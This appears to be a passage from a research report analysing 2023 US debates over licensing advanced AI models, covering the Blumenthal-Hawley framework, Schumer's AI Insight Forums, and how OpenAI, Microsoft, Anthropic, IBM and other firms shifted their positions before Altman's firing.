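Among the senators, only Blumenthal argued for licensing at the hearing. He called for a "licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk" AI development, the same phrase he used in July (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Hawley spent his time on children, jobs and Microsoft's business in China. Klobuchar thanked both men for their leadership on the framework but asked about election deepfakes and payment for local journalism, and Blackburn asked about foreign influence campaigns and surveillance.

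Two of the others sounded doubtful. Kennedy told the witnesses that "we're not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and that Congress was more likely to take "baby steps". His own bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would only give consumers the right to know when AI had produced something and who owned the system. Hirono wondered what avoiding half measures could mean for a technology that anyone could use for anything, when other regulations already covered many of those uses.

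Ossoff is harder to classify. As in May, he took no position on licensing, but he said "we're going to have to write legislation" and kept pressing for language that could define its scope. His questioning raised several difficulties, including how anyone could police a small, dangerous model without intrusive surveillance, but produced few answers that could go in a bill.

### The promised bill

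Blumenthal and Hawley intended to write legislation. Kang (2023) interviewed both on 7 September and reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that they planned to introduce bills based on the framework. On 11 September Blumenthal described a measure the two were working on, according to News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023). The next day he told the hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

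Reporters disagreed about what Blumenthal meant. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* took him to mean passing a law in 2023, while Duball and LaCasse, in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, took him to mean introducing one. The second reading is more plausible. Blumenthal had told the news site CTInsider that he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, and creating a new federal agency in under four months would have been extraordinary. He may also have been speaking only for himself, because at the hearing he corrected "we hope" to "I hope, at least".

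Public signs of progress are scarce after that week. In an email to supporters on 14 September, *A new framework for regulating AI*, Blumenthal (2023) called the framework "a first step". He had promised more hearings to "build a coalition of support for legislation" (*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). But the subcommittee does not appear to have held another hearing on AI before Altman's firing, and there is no sign that another senator signed on to the framework.

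By late October there was apparently still no bill text. On 24 October the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to codify the framework and explained what a bill would need to contain, which suggests that no draft was circulating. Two days later, CSET (2023) still described it as a framework in a review of Senate AI proposals. The idea had not disappeared, though. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a law firm's October overview, presented the framework as a bipartisan approach separate from Schumer's forums.

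Other AI bills moved faster. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Klobuchar, Coons and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their Section 230 bill within weeks of the May hearing. But that bill added a clause to an existing law, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Hawley's office. A licensing bill would have to create an institution and settle all the questions the framework had left open.

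The lack of a draft is therefore weak evidence that either senator had lost interest. Congress was also distracted. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told TechTarget in September that a possible government shutdown and a new impeachment inquiry into President Biden could derail any legislation, although he thought an AI law had good prospects over one to two years. Congress narrowly avoided the shutdown, as Patlan and Lau (2023) noted in *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*.

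Blumenthal still had six weeks to meet his end-of-year deadline when OpenAI's board fired Altman. There is no public sign that a bill was close to completion, though someone who believes the backlash explanation could argue that the crisis interrupted the drafting. The two senators did not give up on the subject. In 2025 they introduced a bill, described in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment.

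### How much momentum there was

On 15 September the trade newsletter Communications Daily reported that the idea of a licensing regime for AI was "gaining momentum". The article, *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans*, linked the idea to Senators Graham, Blumenthal, Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Graham and Warren had introduced a bill to create a commission to oversee digital companies, and the newsletter called it the first bill to envision AI licensing.

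The only new name here is Warren, who did not sit on the Judiciary Committee. She and Graham had introduced their bill in late July, so her support predated September. With her and Welch, there were five known supporters of some form of licensing, the same five as at the end of July.

Hawley's support remained the most qualified. Less than a week after putting his name to a framework with audits and required testing programmes, he told Communications Daily that a licensing regime could be "sensible" if it provided transparency into a company's operations. That sounds much like the disclosure system he had described to Axios in July. His signature still counts as movement toward licensing, because he had now published specific conditions with a Democrat.

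The same Communications Daily article reported opposition from Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, who argued that American licences would not control companies using AI in China or India and could put the United States at a disadvantage. Ted Cruz of Texas told Bloomberg that he would not support a "heavy-handed" federal regime, according to Patlan and colleagues. Their objections show how hard it would have been to find Republican votes beyond Graham and Hawley, but they do not show support falling, because neither man had previously supported licensing.

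Other reports of momentum that week were about broader proposals than licensing. Axios (2023) reported on 14 September that Michael Bennet's proposal for an agency to regulate large digital platforms, including their AI, was "picking up steam". It added that Schumer had heard support for an agency at his first forum but had not backed the idea outright. An agency need not issue licences, as Tom Wheeler's position shows. Duball and LaCasse wrote of momentum towards AI legislation in general. They also covered a Senate Commerce hearing, held the same afternoon as Blumenthal's, where several senators were more concerned about privacy. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, found it "a bit annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had still not passed a data privacy law.

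The September framework was more detailed than earlier proposals, and Hawley was more committed than before, but both sponsors already supported licensing. September was a peak only if support fell afterwards, and there is no sign that either sponsor softened his position before 17 November.

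## Did Schumer's AI Insight Forums cool interest in licensing?

Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums may have slowed licensing, but there is little sign that they changed anyone's mind about it. By the time OpenAI's board fired Altman, Schumer had held six of the nine closed meetings. Some guests raised licensing at the first, and a guest at the second called for it in writing. The later sessions were mostly about jobs, bias, elections and privacy. Schumer had announced most of the topics in June, when support for licensing was rising, so the change in focus probably doesn't reflect a retreat from it.

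### Why Schumer held the forums

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at a Washington think tank (CSIS (2023)). He thought ordinary hearings, in which each senator asks five minutes of questions on a different issue, were too slow for AI. If Congress relied on them, he said, "we simply won't be able to come up with the right policies". He wanted developers, critics, unions and security experts to debate around one table and do years of work in a few months.

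Schumer's three co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and later wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other candidly. That is presumably why they kept reporters out.

The forums had no power to write or approve a bill. Schumer said in June that the committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of Congress's work on AI, and he named Blumenthal and Hawley among the senators whose input he wanted. *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, likewise promised to keep the committees "in the driver's seat". So Blumenthal and Hawley did not need to wait for Schumer, and they held the hearing on their framework the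 day before his first forum. But as majority leader, Schumer largely decided which bills reached the Senate floor, and he was planning a comprehensive AI package, so anyone with a proposal had good reason to want it included.

Schumer did not mention licences or a new agency in the June speech. He wanted "guardrails" but said "innovation must be our North Star". He expected no consensus in some areas and said Congress should still pursue the others. This approach was bad for licensing from the beginning, because a proposal with determined opponents would probably have to wait even if most participants liked it.

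### The first forum

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators at the first forum, on 13 September. About 60 per cent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The others included union leaders and civil rights advocates, but only one academic, Deborah Raji, who studies bias in algorithms at Berkeley. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, which the other senators could listen to but not ask questions in.

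Schumer asked his guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised a hand. They agreed much less on what that role should be. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* reported that opinions had diverged on ideas like the Blumenthal-Hawley proposal. Schumer told reporters that some people had mentioned licensing and testing, but that "no consensus emerged yet".

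He apparently said this before the afternoon session, which was supposed to go deeper into regulatory questions such as licensing, according to Axios (2023). He gave a second briefing after that session. In Roll Call's account, he talked about health care, displaced workers and the 2024 election, but not about any progress on licences.

The raised hands are almost useless as evidence about licensing. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, raised his hand, yet attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that he opposed the licences other companies favoured. Someone who wanted only a disclaimer on AI-generated election advertisements could also have raised a hand, as could Tom Wheeler, who wanted binding standards without licences. Guests would also have found it awkward to answer no to the majority leader in front of two-thirds of the Senate. Marco Rubio, who did not attend, was unimpressed by the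 agreement and told Communications Daily that people who run big companies favour regulation because only they can afford to deal with regulators.

The guests also disagreed about who should regulate AI. Musk wanted a federal department of AI, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023). Others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has no licensing power. Schumer said a new agency was "one of the biggest questions we have to answer". The law firm Mintz's newsletter *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) listed the choice of regulator as one of the day's topics.

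Schumer's statement that there was no consensus does not show that support was falling, since there had been no consensus in May either. Krishna was defending the position IBM had already taken in May. The published accounts of the meeting do not name anyone who had switched from backing licences to opposing them. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) even judged that the forum had strengthened Washington's consensus for a strong government role in AI, though quick action remained unlikely.

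### Complaints about the format

Three of the five senators known to support licensing criticised the first forum. Warren attended, but she called closed-door sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for developing legislation and asked why even the press had to stay outside. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected to inviting the biggest monopolists to advise Congress and then shutting out the public. Graham also stayed away and told Communications Daily that the forum was like trying to solve alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors.

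All three were objecting to how much influence the companies would have over the rules, not to regulation itself. Graham wanted to get social media companies "under control" before taking their advice on AI.

Their complaints may still have hurt licensing a little. Schumer was using the forums to look for bipartisan agreement, and Graham and Hawley, the only two Republicans known to support licensing, were the most likely to bring it into that agreement. Both chose to stay away from the first forum, the best-attended AI meeting of the year, though they could not have asked questions there anyway.

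### Innovation and money in October

The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. It lasted three hours, half as long as the first, and attracted far less attention. The 21 guests included the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalists John Doerr and Marc Andreessen, who had published his manifesto the week before. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, who would criticise effective altruism after Altman's firing, also attended. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, sent representatives.

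Schumer asked for another show of hands, on whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding, and again everyone agreed, according to TIME. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he told the Senate that nearly everybody regarded $32 billion as "really a floor, not a ceiling". The figure came from the bipartisan National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended in 2021 that annual non-defence spending on AI research rise to that level. Rounds proposed reaching it in three years, starting with $8 billion and doubling it twice.

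Schumer learned more from this second vote than from the first, because the guests endorsed a particular policy and, at least roughly, a price. There is no report that he ever asked for a show of hands on licences. A September vote on them could not have been unanimous, because Krishna, who opposed licensing, was there.

But licensing and funding both came up at the first forum, so funding did not replace licensing between the first and the second. Another guest told Roll Call that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the commission, suggested the $32 billion at the first forum. The funding proposal had no obvious opponents, and it went further than licensing.

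The clearest request for licences at any of the six forums came from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March call for a pause. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted for the second forum, Tegmark (2023) asked Congress to require independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system. He asked for the same requirements for narrower systems with high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure.

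Tegmark's licence was much stricter than the one Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined. He wanted each developer to prove that its system was suitable for deployment before releasing it. Auditors would start before training by checking the developer's safety and security procedures. Systems far beyond human ability, which he thought nobody could control, would get no licence until adequate protections existed.

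Tegmark also addressed open models, which the two senators had not mentioned. Auditors would assess the danger of publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who has them run a copy. The licence could then limit publication. Developers would also have to register large training runs and large purchases or rentals of computing hardware. Tegmark, at least, wanted registration in addition to licensing, not as a softer substitute. He wanted a central federal authority for general-purpose AI, but thought existing rules could cover many narrower systems with only minor changes.

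It is unclear whether anybody discussed this proposal at the forum. Tegmark told TIME that another attendee shut him down when he brought up one part of his case, the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully many of the business guests argued for regulation. According to Miller, the greatest tension was over how much regulation was reasonable. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found this tension "very visible in the room" but not insurmountable.

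When Schumer reported to the Senate in October, he urged Congress to spend more and act quickly, and he warned that if China took the lead in AI it would set authoritarian values for the technology. He repeated that only government could provide guardrails. He did not mention licences, but he had also left them out of what sounded like a prepared summary outside the first forum in September, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, and brought them up only while describing the disagreements to reporters. His October takeaways were therefore no less favourable to licensing than his September ones.

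The four hosts also introduced a bill around this time, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would reward people for finding flaws in AI systems and require reports on topics such as AI in finance and the military. None of the four was among the five known supporters of licensing, so the bill's modest scope is not evidence that they had backed away from it.

### Particular uses in November

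Schumer held two forums on 1 November. The morning session was about the workforce, and its 15 guests included leaders from five unions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks, Third AI Insight Forum*, his main conclusions were that government should protect workers from displacement, pay for more technical training and admit more skilled immigrants.

The afternoon session had 16 guests and covered "high-impact" uses of AI, such as lending, medicine and criminal justice. Schumer opened it by saying there was a lot of talk about doomsday scenarios, but that "real people are experiencing real pain" from systems already in use (*Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Fourth AI Insight Forum*). He was introducing a session on present harms and had planned a later one on doomsday scenarios, so the remark doesn't show that he was turning away from the safety advocates.

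Some of the November guests wanted some of the safeguards that licensing would provide. Bonnie Castillo, who led the union National Nurses United, asked for a law requiring employers to show that workplace AI was safe and fair. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told Miller that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, did not appear to work at all. He suggested minimum performance requirements for AI that makes especially consequential decisions. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group recorded that some participants wanted high-impact systems tested before deployment.

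Like a licence, these requests put the burden of proof on whoever sells or uses a system, but they concerned hospital software and hiring tools. OpenAI could have released a successor to GPT-4 without meeting any of them, unless somebody wanted to use it for one of those purposes. IBM had recommended a similar approach in May.

The morning forum on 8 November was about elections, and its 18 guests mostly discussed fake political material and whether labels would help voters recognise it. Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted testing before and after deployment, similar to an environmental impact assessment. Jennifer Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, replied in effect that existing law was enough in many cases, because intimidating voters is illegal whether or not someone uses AI to do it. In his closing statement, Schumer called for quick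 action before the 2024 elections (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum*).

The afternoon forum, on privacy and liability, came closer to the question of who should regulate AI. Chris Lewis, president of the consumer group Public Knowledge, asked for an expert digital regulator, which he thought could keep up with new technology better than Congress. So the proposal for a new agency still had support nine days before the firing, although Lewis did not, in the published accounts, ask for it to issue licences.

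Other guests argued for restraint. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Castro warned against rushing to regulate, arguing that many fears about AI and privacy would fade with time. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher and an executive at a medical AI company, wanted rules for specific applications.

Mark Surman, who ran the Mozilla Foundation, had expected other guests to present open models as a threat to national security, and he was surprised that the discussion was not divisive. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that both open and closed models carried risks and that the real question was how to release open ones responsibly. The conversation was milder than Tegmark had wanted, since he would have let a licensing authority forbid the release of a model's weights. But neither he nor the large AI developers attended this forum, so it is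 weak evidence of what they thought by November.

Miller listed eleven senators, besides the hosts, who attended some part of the two sessions on 8 November. They included Booker and Durbin, who in May had wanted a new agency, but none of the five licensing supporters and no Republicans. Attendance was much lower than at the first forum, though the first had let senators see Musk, Gates and Zuckerberg in one room.

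### Whether the agenda moved away from licensing

Between September and November, the forums moved from broad questions about regulation towards money and particular uses of AI, but Schumer had already listed nearly all of these subjects in June. The table gives his topics in their original order, each with the forum that seems to match it best.

| Topic in Schumer's June speech | When a forum covered it |
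|---|---|
| Asking the right questions | 13 September |
| AI innovation | 24 October |
| Copyright and intellectual property | 29 November |
| Use cases and risk management | 1 November |
| Workforce | 1 November |
| National security | 6 December |
| Doomsday scenarios | 6 December |
| AI's role in our social world | 8 November |
| Transparency, explainability and alignment | 29 November |
| Privacy and liability | 8 November |

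Schumer did not say in June that he would follow this order, and he changed parts of it. He added a session on elections, which had an obvious deadline, moved privacy earlier, and moved copyright and national security later. Doomsday scenarios were seventh on the June list of ten and became the eighth forum of nine, so the subject was already due late before licensing proved divisive. Innovation was second on the June list, and Schumer confirmed it as the next topic in an interview with Axios (2023) on the day of the first forum, so the move to it was not a reaction to the disagreement in September.

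Extreme risk was the main reason to license frontier models in particular, but the forums did not reach it until the session on doomsday scenarios on 6 December, almost three weeks after the firing on 17 November. Bengio and Russell, who had both recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, were guests at that session and at none of the earlier ones.

The guest lists cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, because almost nobody attended more than one forum. The six forums had 108 guests in total, chosen to discuss different subjects. If the October guests were more supportive of research funding than of licensing, the simplest explanation is that Schumer had invited investors and scientists to talk about innovation.

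A better argument is that the forums hurt licensing by using up time. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, later called the series a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry (Kak and Myers West). They were writing about AI regulation in general, and their criticism is partly unfair, because only 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry and committees could still hold hearings and write bills.

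But on 25 October, four months after announcing the forums, Schumer was still encouraging committees to "begin drawing up" bipartisan legislation. This delay was a greater risk to a licensing bill than to a spending bill, because so much about licensing was still unsettled. Klon Kitchen, a technology policy consultant, told TIME that month that ambitious laws would become much harder to pass in 2024, once the presidential election began to dominate. He expected Congress to settle for "incremental, narrow fixes".

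## Did AI companies withdraw their support before November?

No major AI company publicly dropped its support for licensing between May and 17 November 2023, though only OpenAI and Microsoft had clearly asked for licences. Over the same period, Altman increasingly spoke as if strict rules could wait, and IBM attacked licensing more directly than it had in May.

### OpenAI's request in writing

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Foundation models are models that developers can adapt to many different tasks. OpenAI was responding to a call for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

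Under this plan, a developer might need a licence to create any model likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe. The licence could require the developer to assess the model's risks before release and adopt the best available security. OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power, which would give the government a second way to enforce the rules.

This threshold would rise over time. Once a model had proved safe, developers would need a licence only to go beyond its level. GPT-4 would presumably have been exempt if the regulator judged it safe, but OpenAI's next major model probably would not. So in June OpenAI, like Altman in May, wanted to spare products already on sale, but its plan would not have delayed licensing for long. The company also wanted developers to need permission before training, which is stricter than the licence to deploy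 that Microsoft's Brad Smith described in September.

OpenAI worded all this cautiously, saying what licensees "could" have to do rather than what they should, and noting that many design questions remained open. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that OpenAI had called for a new agency to issue the licences. Altman had called for one in May, but the company's June comment does not mention a new agency. This omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because the Commerce Department had asked how to hold AI developers accountable, not how to organise the government.

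### Altman's remarks in the autumn

Altman suggested a much higher threshold for regulation on 25 September, during a visit to Taipei. He said that governments could get regulation wrong but that people should not fear it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says possible to get regulation wrong* (2023). In a longer account in Insurance Journal (2023), he said that he also worried about too little regulation, and that OpenAI had been calling for regulation "but only of the most powerful systems". His examples were models with 10,000 times the power of GPT-4, or as smart as human civilisation, which he said "probably deserve some regulation".

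A model twice as capable as GPT-4 could have needed a licence under OpenAI's June proposal, but it would be far below this level. Altman was speaking loosely, though, and did not say whether "power" meant computing power or ability. He may only have wanted an example so extreme that nobody could object to regulating it.

Altman was more explicit in November at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) dates his appearance to Thursday 16 November, the day before the board fired him, while Bloomberg's *Altman Says ‘Heavy Regulation’ on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023) dates it to the Wednesday. The moderator, Laurene Powell Jobs, asked how policymakers could regulate AI companies while leaving room for the technology to change.

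Altman answered that AI did not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations", according to the New Zealand Herald columnist Fran O'Sullivan. He said a model might at some point match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world, and then "maybe we do want some collective global supervision". In summary, he asked governments to trust the industry that AI would become very powerful and frightening, and to "regulate it later".

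Altman admitted this was hard to say without being misunderstood. He did not want policymakers to think he was telling them to ignore present harms or to target small companies and open-source models. He called open source "awesome", and said the industry was concerned with how to get "thoughtful guardrails on the real frontier models" without regulatory capture.

Bloomberg took him to mean that big regulatory changes would be needed soon, which is hard to reconcile with a timeline of a couple of model generations. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, and at that pace, two more generations would have taken more than five years.

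Altman had therefore narrowed his request, at least in timing, but had not reversed it. He still wanted governments to supervise the most powerful models eventually, and "heavy regulation" is a vague term that might not include a light licence. But in June his company had described a licence that its next model might need, and by November he was telling executives that heavy rules could wait. That answer would have given senators little reason to treat a licensing bill as urgent that winter.

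Altman may have been reacting to the criticism he had complained about on a podcast that autumn. The crisis cannot explain the change, because the board had not yet fired him.

### Microsoft's blueprint

On 25 May, nine days after Altman testified, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It endorsed his call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them. The plan was the most detailed that any large company offered in 2023, and it explains how licensing might have worked.

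Microsoft proposed different rules for three layers of the technology. It wanted to leave the top layer, the applications that people use, mainly to existing law. For example, a bank may not discriminate when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision. Existing agencies would need more AI experts but in many areas no new powers. Microsoft wanted licences for the two layers underneath, the most capable models and the data centres that run them.

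To get a licence for a model, a developer would have to tell the regulator about large training runs in advance, check the model for dangerous abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The remaining risks would determine how widely the developer could deploy the model, and it would have to keep monitoring the model afterwards.

In choosing the threshold, Microsoft faced the trade-off that Altman had described to the Senate. It preferred to base the threshold on the abilities that make a model dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define these well. It therefore proposed starting with the computing power used in training and replacing that measure "in short order".

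Licensing data centres was meant to make developers' licences enforceable. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of specialised hardware. Microsoft's example was the Iowa site where OpenAI had developed GPT-4, which had more than 10,000 advanced chips. A data centre operator would need its own licence, which would depend on its physical security and cybersecurity. It might also have to report any customer using enough computing power for a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. A developer without a licence would then have trouble finding anywhere to train its model.

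This would not help much once a model existed. Microsoft itself pointed out that moving a model's weights between countries was "currently trivial".

Microsoft would also have been well placed to get both licences. It sold computing power to AI developers, so a smaller rival might have had to rent a licensed data centre from Microsoft or one of its few competitors. Microsoft said developers should have several suppliers to choose from and could qualify with their own data centres. That would have reduced Microsoft's advantage, but only over developers that could afford to build a data centre.

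Microsoft also did not want licences for everything. For AI that the federal government buys for critical decisions, it proposed only that suppliers certify for themselves that they followed a risk-management framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Whether Microsoft changed its mind

Smith was still defending the plan in September. In his written testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee, Smith (2023) referred the senators to the May blueprint for details. In the version Microsoft published, he also said that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework included many of the company's principles.

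The one possible retreat was on whether training a model should require a licence. The blueprint's licence covered developing or deploying a model, whereas Smith told Senator Ossoff that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. But deployment had been his main concern from the beginning. On the day Microsoft released the blueprint, he said an agency should know about the testing "before such a model is deployed", according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*. In City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*, he likewise told a British audience that a powerful model would probably have to pass a safety review before deployment.

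His remark in September that no single agency could deal with everything also showed little change in Microsoft's position. In May, the company had already wanted existing agencies to handle most uses of AI.

### Anthropic's rules for dangerous models

Anthropic also wrote to the Commerce Department in June, and its proposals came close to licensing without asking for it by name. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed that developers register large training runs with their own government before starting them. Developers would have to report the model's size, the computing power used, a safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. The government would keep the register confidential.

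Anthropic suggested that this duty might begin at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. Like Microsoft, it regarded a computing threshold as a stopgap. It thought a model's danger depended on what the model could do, such as copy itself onto the internet and earn money, or help design weapons.

Registration alone would not have let the government stop anyone. But Anthropic also wanted to set a risk threshold once researchers had developed good enough tests. If a model fell below the threshold, its developer could release it after checking that they had met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt, regulators would review the case, and the developer could not release the model until its safeguards improved.

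Anthropic did not specify who would make the final decision. If the regulator made it, this would amount to licensing for dangerous models, but if the developer did, it would be closer to self-certification with a duty to report. In July Dario Amodei wanted an agency to enforce such tests, which makes it more likely that Anthropic meant the regulator to decide.

Anthropic's main reservation was about timing. It wanted outside experts to try to make every advanced model misbehave before release, but most people with the skill to do this worked for the AI companies. It therefore asked the government to fund better tests first and require them later. Anthropic had taken this cautious view from the start, and there is no sign that it asked for less between July and Sam Altman's firing in November.

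*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, includes a table of company positions that puts "licensing and/or registration" in a single row and credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with support. The entry for Anthropic lists only registration, so anyone who copied the total without reading the entries would wrongly count Anthropic as a supporter of licensing.

### Google and IBM

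Google preferred throughout that existing agencies regulate AI. In a mid-May white paper quoted in Microsoft's blueprint, Google called on governments to have each sector's regulators update their rules for AI. In its June comment to the Commerce Department, Google asked for a "hub-and-spoke" system, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). NIST, as the hub, would give technical advice to the regulators of finance, health care and other sectors. Google contrasted this system with a "Department of AI".

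NIST has no power to enforce rules, as the Washington Examiner objected, but under Google's plan the other regulators would do the enforcing. The more serious gap is that a general-purpose model has no obvious regulator until somebody uses it in a bank or a hospital. Google was still recommending the same approach in July, and none of its known statements by mid-November suggests that it had ever supported licences, so it had no support to withdraw.

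IBM became more opposed to licensing. In May its witness, Christina Montgomery, had opposed a new agency but conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. According to Axios, the company told the White House science office on 7 July that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" to AI's complex value chain (the series of companies that build a model, adapt it and put it to use). IBM also argued that licences could not keep up with the constantly changing understanding of AI's risks, and it asked the government to empower "every agency to be an AI agency".

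IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, took up the argument in August, when he told an Indian news agency that governments should regulate bad uses of AI and not hold up the whole technology (IANS, *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech*, 2023). He then went further and opposed "an AI licensing regime" outright in an undated article. The article is probably from about September, because Krishna used its main slogan, "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms", in a statement that techitcom's *AI and You* connects with Schumer's first forum.

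Krishna argued that licences would raise costs, hold back open-source developers and "cement the market power of a few players". He compared AI to computer chips, saying the government has never licensed the invention of a new chip but does regulate when, where and how people use them. The comparison works well for a program that only scores loan applications, but less well for a chatbot with many uses, the problem Senator Hirono had raised with IBM in May.

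In late September Montgomery used the argument more openly against IBM's rivals, saying that the rules could not be "written by a handful of companies" (Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*). When President Biden signed his executive order at the end of October, IBM welcomed it and again called for risk-based rules and support for open-source development (ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*).

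Since May, IBM had moved from preferring an alternative to licensing to campaigning against licensing. This may not strictly have contradicted its earlier position, because Montgomery had accepted licences for certain tools, while Krishna was rejecting a licensing system for AI in general.

### Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI

Meta had not taken a position on licensing by 10 July, according to Axios. It had reason to be wary, since it was preparing to offer its LLaMA language model for commercial use and let outsiders download it. That would be hard to do under a licence that required a developer to control its model after release.

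Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, said on the APEC panel with Altman that Meta had consulted White House officials and elected leaders while developing Llama 2, because companies can't just ask people to trust them. Such consultation left the final decision with Meta, and the company's position on licences was still unknown when OpenAI's board fired Altman.

Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, was sceptical of licensing in July. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, told Axios that the company was "hesitant" about a licence that would let a handful of firms continue advanced research while shutting out other developers. He thought regulators first needed to know what they were measuring, because a model's risk depends on many things, including its data quality and internet access. He wanted more money for NIST to work this out. His argument supports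 delaying licences but doesn't necessarily rule them out.

Nvidia entered the debate in September, when William Dally accepted licences only for some high-risk uses. He also said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint for AI development and that the United States should not drive developers to places with a friendlier "regulatory climate", according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*.

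Microsoft disagreed with Dally about the chokepoint, having called advanced data centres "an effective control point" in May. Microsoft ran such data centres, so it had a commercial interest in its view, as Nvidia had in Dally's. Dally was right that a finished model is easy to copy and move, but Microsoft was describing an earlier stage, when a developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

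### What had changed by mid-November

| Company | Early position | Last known position before the firing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for models more capable than those already shown to be safe (June) | No heavy regulation for a couple of generations (November) | Narrowed |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and their data centres (May) | Licences for frontier models, mostly at deployment (September) | Almost none |
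| Anthropic | Registration, and tests that could halt a release (June) | Compulsory tests before release (July) | None |
| Google | Existing regulators, advised by NIST (June) | Existing regulators (July) | None |
| IBM | Rules for uses, with licences for some tools (May) | No licensing regime for AI (September) | Hardened |
| Meta | No position (July) | No known position | None |
| Stability AI | Hesitant about licences (July) | The same | Only one statement |
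| Nvidia | Licences for some high-risk uses only (September) | The same | Only one statement |

The opponents became more vocal, but it is not clear that their number grew. Stability AI gave its view because a reporter was writing about licensing, and Nvidia because the Senate had invited it to testify. Either company might have said the same in May if asked. IBM is the only one of the eight companies whose opposition clearly grew.

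Only some of the endorsements were clearly limited to future models from the start. Altman set this limit on the first day, when he said that the licence would come in "as we head toward AGI" (Gorrell, in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*), and OpenAI repeated it in June. Microsoft was less clear. It said it wanted to regulate only the few very advanced models, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", but it used GPT-4 as an example of a highly capable model. On a natural reading, Microsoft's licence would have covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while OpenAI's would not.

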